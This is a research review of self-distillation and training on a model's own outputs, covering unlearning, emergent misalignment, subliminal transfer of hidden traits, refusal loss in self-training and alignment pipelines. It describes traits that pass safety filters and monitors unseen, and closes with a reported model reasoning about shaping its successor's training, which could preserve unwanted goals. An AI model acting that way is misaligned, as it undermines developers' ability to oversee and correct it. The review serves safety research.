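Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the effect of a student's starting weights. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They trained an identical network, the "oracle", on the English text alone. Two students then learned to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both matched the oracle almost perfectly by the end.

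Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had not been trained on Korean before. The same happened with arithmetic models when multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. A model can therefore keep an ability in its weights even when its outputs closely match those of a model without it.

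Developers rarely have an oracle, but they can approximate one by unlearning, or training a model to suppress an ability. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on text it should forget. Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods and distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized network of the same design. The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

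The student's robustness also depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3 per cent on the unwanted ones. The weakest method left it with 62 and 6.8 per cent, and distilling that teacher produced a less robust student.

To avoid the full cost of a new network, Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which starts the student from damaged weights:

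(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

At α = 0 the student keeps the suppressed weights, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Raising α made relearning slower but required more distillation to recover the wanted abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a larger pretrained model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect the student had too little training, because its distillation text amounted to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data.

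These experiments support self-distillation as a second step, after another method has suppressed the behaviour. The first step, unlearning, used labelled examples of what to remove. If the teacher still showed the behaviour, a student with new weights could learn it from the teacher's outputs. The benefit came from a single round of distillation into new or damaged weights, not from simplification building up over many rounds.

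### Removing unlikely tokens from a misaligned model

A student project at Stanford tested repeated self-distillation without a separate unlearning step. The students fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice until it showed emergent misalignment. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and kept the original weights fixed. The adapter had a rank of one, meaning it could change a layer's weights in only one direction.

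They then ran ten rounds of the simple self-distillation that Zhang and colleagues had used for code. In each round, the model answered 1,024 prompts and trained on all its answers. It sampled these answers at a temperature of 1.6, with top-k set to 20 and top-p to 0.8.

GPT-4o, another language model, scored 400 answers to eight general questions from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The severely misaligned model in the table is the same fine-tuned model with its original adapter amplified five times.

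| Training setup | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after | Mean alignment before | Mean alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter, amplified five times for testing | 17.5% | 13.5% | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| New adapter on mildly misaligned model | 10.2% | 5.8% | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| The same new adapter, amplified 20 times for testing | 10.2% | 0.5% | 77.0 | 89.3 |
| New adapter on severely misaligned model | 15.2% | 19.0% | 54.5 | 54.1 |

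The proposed explanation for the different outcomes is truncation, which excludes unlikely tokens during sampling. Self-distillation removes misaligned tokens if they are unlikely enough to be excluded, but training can reinforce them if they are likely enough to remain.

To check this, the students asked the models for historical dinner guests and measured the probabilities of the first name in the answer. The total probability of a set of dictators' names was 0.23 per cent in the mildly misaligned model and 1.58 per cent in the severely misaligned one. For a set of more acceptable names, including "Albert" and "Marie", it was 35.5 per cent in the mildly misaligned model and 12.2 per cent in the severely misaligned one. These figures fit the explanation but do not show which names survived truncation. In a separate count, 0.51 per cent of the mildly misaligned model's samples still gave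 a dictator's name, although the explanation requires truncation to remove such names.

The improvement depended on the direction in which self-distillation changed the model. Ten rounds of self-distillation rotated the original adapter's output direction by about 14 degrees. Three random rotations of the same size left the share of misaligned answers between 16.5 and 17.5 per cent.

Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The starting models in the first and last rows of the table are mathematically equivalent, yet their measured rates were 17.5 and 15.2 per cent. With 400 answers per test, chance could explain the fall to 13.5 per cent and the rise to 19.0 per cent. The fall to 0.5 per cent is much too large to be chance, but it required amplifying the new adapter after training. The project also used only one base model, one harmful dataset and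 one judge.

Even if the explanation is right, truncation selects only by probability, so it would remove a rare useful answer from the tail as readily as a harmful one.

### Visible traits over many rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's own outputs strengthens or weakens traits visible in those outputs. They gave each model one of seven traits, including misalignment, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a superstitious belief in luck. In their main loops, they trained a fresh copy of the initial model in each cycle on the outputs of the previous cycle's model. Another model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

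Most traits persisted or faded. With enough training examples, a mystical style of writing called "bliss" lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing stronger. A trait grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 trials that used free-form documents instead of chat answers.

Amplification was also hard to reproduce in chat training. The belief in luck grew when it was introduced with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues reran the 24-example case ten times from the same first model with different random seeds, and none of the runs reproduced the amplification. In similar reruns for sycophancy, five of ten runs reproduced it. Models whose traits grew usually also became less coherent, and one eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

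Under direct preference optimization (DPO), by contrast, traits often grew steadily when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, and many of these models stayed fairly coherent. DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so each cycle pushed the model further from its starting behaviour. Amplification mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial weights.

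These results show that repeated self-distillation does not always remove unwanted behaviour, but they do not show that it always makes the behaviour worse. Restarting from the initial model limited how much the traits grew but did not reliably remove them, because they remained visible in the data.

### How traits pass through unrelated data

Filtering visible signs of a trait out of the training data may not stop a student from acquiring it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires its teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' setup, in which the teacher continues sequences of numbers while instructed to love a particular animal. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. The student trains on these without the instruction,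 and may then name the same animal when asked for its favourite.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that code and written reasoning could also transmit traits, but that transfer failed when teacher and student came from different original models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven more tasks. It also proposes a way to detect a hidden trait without knowing the trait beforehand, using the component that weight updates from different datasets share.

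Screening can also fail more generally. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a model misaligned.

### The one-gradient-step argument

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights that start at zero. Its preference for owls is 3w₁ + w₂, and its output on a number task is w₁ + w₂. One gradient step towards a stronger owl preference moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, say to 0.3 and 0.1. The updated model, which is the teacher, has an owl preference of 1.0 and a number output of 0.4.

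A student that also starts at zero learns to produce 0.4 on the number task. Gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.2, and its owl preference becomes 0.8, although it trained only on the number task.

In general, let Δ_T be the teacher's small step from the shared weights. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the student's training inputs change with the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs differ by about JΔ_T, so one gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by

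Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T,

where ε is a small learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_S · Δ_T = ε‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The teacher moved in the direction that lowers its own loss fastest, so to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss, whatever inputs the student trains on. If the two steps have zero overlap, the student's step leaves the loss unchanged to the same approximation. If the student starts from different weights, J may differ too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

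The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from real digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

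The students never trained on digits or digit labels, yet they correctly classified an average of 55.3 per cent of test digits over 100 runs. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent, and guessing would give about 10 per cent. The gradient for copying the extra outputs also pointed towards better digit recognition in about 78 per cent of steps, but the alignment was weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075.

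When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each gradient, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, while the student still learned the extra outputs equally well. This is strong evidence that the weak alignment caused the transfer. However, removing the aligned part required knowing the trait. A penalty that kept the student close to its initial outputs did not require this knowledge, but it reduced accuracy only to 49.0 per cent.

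### When subliminal learning works in language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that a single direction in the model's internal activations explains most of the transfer. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the teacher's numbers. Adding the student's shift to the original model reproduced the preference, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half of the effect.

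This helps explain why only some traits transfer. In tests on 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were generally those that Blank and colleagues could also produce by adding the teacher's direction to the original model. It may also explain why transfer between models often fails, because a direction from one model was much less useful for predicting another's numbers.

The effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues tested a preference for wolves in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 1.0 per cent with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. In their tests, subliminal learning disappeared when training changed all the model's weights.

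Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They treat this as part of the mechanism, whereas Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. In the digit experiment, transfer occurred even though all the weights were trained, so it does not depend on LoRA in every network. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results with its models cannot show whether subliminal learning in large language models depends on LoRA.

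How often the student shows the trait also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that accompanied its training data. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with this prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues removed it. A safety test with a different system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

### Ten generations of subliminal learning

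Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a subliminal trait over ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it produce 30,000 number sequences and kept only those made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on these sequences and generated the next set. They repeated this process in three separate chains.

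The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so the trait had faded but not disappeared.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had moved in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. At one layer, the tenth generation still had 57.5 per cent of the teacher's shift. Without the system prompt, these students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations still showed some of the shift. When they added the students' overall change in activations to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers, even without the system prompt. The students had therefore kept information that could produce the trait, although their own answers no longer showed it.

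The chains may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because they produced many sequences that passed the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, the share of sequences that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In another chain, whose teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, few sequences passed and the trait disappeared. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the trait would disappear or level off.

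Every student started from the same original model, which favours subliminal transfer but prevents weight changes from accumulating directly. Vo and colleagues do not establish whether the hidden trait would grow if each student continued from its predecessor's weights under preference training. Roe and colleagues saw visible traits grow in that setting.

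## What the results imply for alignment training that reuses a model's outputs

Roe and colleagues planted traits in models to see whether the traits would grow. Developers also pass traits on deliberately. Many methods for making a language model helpful, honest and safe train it on its own answers, revisions or judgments.

### Where outside information enters each pipeline

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used an early method for training a prompt's effects into a model. They gave a language model a human-written prompt containing example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt. The prompt is privileged information because the model has it when producing the training targets but not when learning to match them.

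*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) adds self-criticism. The model answers a harmful request, uses a principle to criticize its answer, and rewrites the answer. Training on the rewritten answers produces a new model, which writes pairs of answers to further requests. A model then chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. People write the principles and rate answers for helpfulness.

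In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them itself. It then trains with DPO on the best and worst answers, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch. The outside information comes mainly from human-written examples used before the first round. Over the experiment's two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent.

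Character training gives a model a consistent personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts with a hand-written constitution for each of 11 personas. It then trains the model with DPO on pairs of answers, and finally on introspective text that the model generates about itself. The method goes through these stages once.

In Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the results. A new model learns to give the combined answers directly, and its copies help with harder questions in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the idea on algorithmic problems in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, with a program in place of the person.

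The person adds information in every round, but errors can multiply. Suppose a question needs five correct sub-answers, and the copies get each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and the person misses them, the combined answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. If the new model matches that accuracy and a harder question needs five of its answers, accuracy on the harder question falls to about 60 per cent.

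| Pipeline | Outside information | What improves the teacher's answers | Main risk when repeated | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt distillation | the prompt | the prompt | narrower predictions | 1 |
| Constitutional AI | principles, helpfulness ratings | criticism and revision | the judge's mistakes, lost rare answers | 1 |
| Self-rewarding training | starting examples, scoring instructions | choice among several answers | the judge changes with the model | 2 |
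| Open character training | the constitution | the constitution | repetition of dominant traits | 1 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | the person's decisions | sub-answers from several copies | copying errors multiply | open-ended |

Some recent training systems include repeated self-distillation as one component. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of the earlier GLM-4.5 trained its agents with iterative self-distillation and outcome supervision, which checks whether a task succeeded. For GLM-5, they built reinforcement learning algorithms that learn continuously from long interactions. In such a system, the number of training steps is a better guide to the risk of drift than the number of rounds.

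The results on sampling and filtering transfer most directly to these pipelines because, with any model, a filter that accepts one kind of answer more often than another raises the favored kind's share of the training data. The shrinkage results require fixed features, a penalty and the same inputs in every round. Fine-tuning a language model for one or two passes rarely meets these conditions, so the fading of weak eigendirections is only an analogy here. The best mixing weights from regression are not a guide to how much human data to use.

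### A cautious answer that appears 1 per cent of the time

Suppose a model gives a cautious answer, such as advice to see a doctor before changing a dose, in 1 per cent of cases. In each round, a filter wrongly rejects 30 per cent of the cautious answers, because they look unhelpful, and 5 per cent of the others. A student then trains on 1,000 accepted answers and copies their frequencies exactly. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

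| Round | Average cautious share, fair filter | Average cautious share, biased filter | Chance that none remain, fair filter | Chance that none remain, biased filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.74% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.22% | 4% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 18% | 82% |

With 10,000 accepted answers per round, the chance that the biased filter eliminates cautious answers within ten rounds falls to about 14 per cent. Their average share still drops to 0.05 per cent, because more samples reduce noise but don't correct the filter's bias. If the filter made the opposite mistakes, rejecting 5 per cent of cautious answers and 30 per cent of the others, the cautious share would grow to about 18 per cent. The model would then hedge on many questions that it should answer directly.

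A real network does not copy frequencies exactly. It may extend caution about one medicine to another, and fine-tuning usually moves it only part of the way towards the data, so the starting weights affect the result. Suppose each student's cautious share moves halfway from its starting value to the share in the filtered data. If every student starts from the original model, the cautious share settles at about 0.79 per cent. If each student continues from its predecessor, the share falls to 0.24 per cent after ten rounds and keeps falling.

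Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, find a similar difference in a model of answering and refusing. Write s for the chance that the teacher refuses a dangerous request and o for the student's odds of refusing before training. A teacher's refusal multiplies those odds by a factor g, and a teacher's answer divides them by g. On average, the trained student refuses with probability

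s × go/(1 + go) + (1 − s) × (o/g)/(1 + o/g).

Suppose g is 3 and every student starts with an 80 per cent chance of refusing, so that o is 4. Repeated rounds then bring the refusal rate to 88 per cent, whatever the first teacher did. If each student instead starts as a copy of its teacher, the outcome depends on the first model. A refusal rate of 60 per cent rises to 62 and then 65 per cent, and eventually approaches 100. A rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.36 and then 0.12 per cent, and eventually approaches zero.

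The second result depends on the model's assumption that a refusal and an answer change the student's log-odds by the same amount. This is doubtful because cross-entropy training makes a larger change after a surprising response, which is why training on exact samples has no average effect. Yi, Cai and colleagues compared their single-model formula with published refusal data, but their predictions for many generations remain untested.

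### Refusals and values during self-training

Self-training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the training has nothing to do with safety. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small chat models for 500 steps with EVOL-RL, in which a model improves at mathematics by working on problems it generates. The share of 520 harmful requests that the models refused fell from 99.0 to 69.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 98.7 to 75.4 for Gemma-2-2B-IT and from 96.2 to 72.1 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps. The models also refused less often after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself tasks and solves them.

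The experiment had no comparison group that trained for equally long on human-written mathematics, so it does not show that self-generated data caused the decline. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute Zero models every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a downward trend in safe responses. Those models started from pretrained versions, not finished assistants, so the result is weaker evidence about the loss of trained refusals. An agent that operates a computer gave clearer evidence. After self-training, it followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

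Safety can also fall when the weights stay the same. In another test by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent summarized strategies from its past work over three rounds. With those summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by agents that had modified themselves without weight updates, compared with 833 in the same number of attempts by unmodified agents. These results are only analogous to self-distillation, but they become directly relevant if a developer trains the next model on such agents' outputs.

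Evidence about values is more mixed. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models rewrite their own prompts in 54 runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model developed a value that favoured deception, manipulation or power-seeking. The study classified the values stated in the prompts, which may not match the models' behaviour, and it did not train any weights.

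Opinions can also become less varied without becoming harmful, and a test for harmful content would not detect this change. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) followed political tweets through chains of models that trained on generated text. The share of politically neutral tweets rose, which suggests that the models produced fewer strong statements over time.

Training a model on its own outputs can also make it safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and 74 per cent of their 1,601 methods used the target model's own outputs. For each problem, the top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

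One method the agents considered is on-policy self-distillation with a teacher that has less context than the student. When the goal is to reduce sycophancy, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees a question without the user's opinion, while the student sees both. This can help only if the model answers well when it doesn't see the user's opinion.

These improvements are evidence for carefully tested self-training, not for long loops, because each method started from the same model and the agents used benchmarks to find out which methods worked. All ten selected methods also lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's capability check allowed these drops because its small samples could reliably rule out only larger ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning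 on other tasks.

### How well the safeguards work

Fixed human data are the most direct protection, but they have to contain the behaviour that developers want to keep. In the cautious-answer example, replacing 100 of the 1,000 training answers with ordinary human ones, of which 1 per cent are cautious, stabilizes the cautious share at about 0.3 per cent. Replacing three with cautious human answers stabilizes it at about 1.1 per cent, and replacing ten raises it to 3.8 per cent, so targeted data can also make a model overcautious. Keeping all earlier data slows the loss of rare answers, but it can't restore a kind of answer that the original data lacked.

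A frozen reference model limits how far preference training can move the model being trained. The loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* rewards each answer by its log-probability under the current model and also uses that model as the reference. The sharpening formula has an exponent of 1 + 1/β per round, so with a penalty strength of β = 2, the exponent on the original probabilities is 1.5 after one round and about 7.6 after five. If the original model remains the reference and only the scorer changes, the exponent rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and never exceeds 2.

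Even this limit may not protect a rare answer. If one answer has a probability of 1 per cent and a single other answer has the rest, an exponent of 2 reduces the rare answer to about 0.01 per cent. A frozen reference therefore limits sharpening but does not identify which rare answers are worth keeping.

Restarting each cycle from the original model prevented most of the growth in traits that Roe and colleagues saw under repeated DPO. Traits still grew when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, but the growth stopped after the second cycle. However, the restarted loops also used the original model as the reference, while the continuing loops used the previous checkpoint, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from resetting the weights and how much from keeping the reference fixed.

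Running only a few rounds reduces the chance that errors accumulate, but no number of rounds is safe in general. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-adjusted win rate of ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7 in round two and fell to 23.4 in round three. Using an average of earlier models as the reference raised the third-round score to 31.6, and learning how much weight to give each model raised it to 38.8. These scores measure the quality of answers, not their safety. Even a short run can do damage, since refusals fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps of the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

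Liu and colleagues also tried to preserve refusals by constraining the model's internal features. They used transcoders, which break a layer's activity into simpler features, to find the features most responsible for refusing, which made up less than 2 per cent of the total. Switching them off in the Llama model reduced its refusal rate from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. During self-training, a penalty kept the refusal features close to their original activity.

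With this anchor, refusals stayed above 95 per cent and the models learned about as much as they did without it. A separate safety reward model preserved refusals less well and reduced the gains in ability. The results need replication, partly because the paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In tests of different strengths on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90 per cent at 0.5. At 0.8, the model also refused up to 18 per cent of harmless requests.

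Developers need tests that contain the rare cases, whichever safeguard they use. If a model gives 10 cautious answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts before training and 7 afterwards, chance could easily explain the difference. The same relative fall would be obvious on 1,000 prompts that all call for caution, where it might be from 900 to 630. The tests should also include similar but harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test that only checks for refusals. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures often have no benchmark, so their method could not target them.

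### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, November 2026) presents a way to estimate, before running a full set of training loops, the risk of losing a rare kind of output. It distinguishes a rare category from its core, the most typical examples. In one test, image generators trained for six rounds on mixtures of T-shirts and bags, with random changes to the generated images before reuse. More than a fifth of the final images still counted as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of its level in the real data.

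The forecast separates chance from learning. Each round uses fixed numbers of real, generated and altered examples, so probability theory gives the distribution of how many rare examples enter the training set. To find out how a model responds to each number, the researchers train many separate models for one generation and measure their outputs. The estimated risk after six rounds is

μP₀P₁P₂P₃P₄P₅h.

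Here μ lists the probabilities of the possible starting counts, each P gives the probabilities of moving from one count to another in one round, and h gives the probability of failure for each final count. Failure means the core has less than half its original share.

The method still needs short pilot chains that run for several rounds. The models from those rounds serve as realistic teachers, generating the data on which the separate models train. For nine of ten types of generator on simple two-dimensional data, the average error in forecasting core loss ranged from 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. In the main image test with altered data, the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a method that assumed each generator copies the proportions in its training data.

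The tenth type, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM, had an average error of 16.4 points. It produced more and more unusual outputs over the rounds, so measurements from the pilot chains no longer described how it learned. Changing its sampling procedure reduced this drift and cut the error to 4.9 points.

This setting is very different from language-model training. The generators trained from scratch on only 128 examples per round, and the image tests covered one pair of clothing classes. A language model has many overlapping kinds of rare behaviour, and fitting thousands of large models would be too expensive. But the distinction between a category and its core is useful for monitoring. A model's overall refusal rate could stay the same while stock phrases replace good refusals, which explain the danger and offer safe help.

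### When a model considers its own training

The calculations so far assume that a model does not choose its answers for their effect on later training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported evidence that this assumption can fail. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that its outputs could become data for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and so shape future models, and it sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do.

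The model's reasoning seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. The same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well in training. Højmark and Newman found this reasoning in standard behavioural tests, not in a self-distillation experiment. Their best guess is that it developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

Reusing outputs gives such a model a more direct way to influence its successor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an answer affects the weights through a reward that someone else defines, whereas in self-distillation the answer itself becomes the training target. A model that can predict this reuse could write examples that favour its current goals, and a filter that checks only correctness or politeness might accept them all. Subliminal learning can also pass traits through apparently unrelated data,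 so screening the text may not be enough.

Højmark and Newman recommend looking for this kind of reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. In a self-distillation loop, developers could also compare a model's answers when its prompt suggests that they will become training data with its answers when the prompt suggests that they won't. A consistent difference would mean that the training data misrepresent how the model behaves in use.
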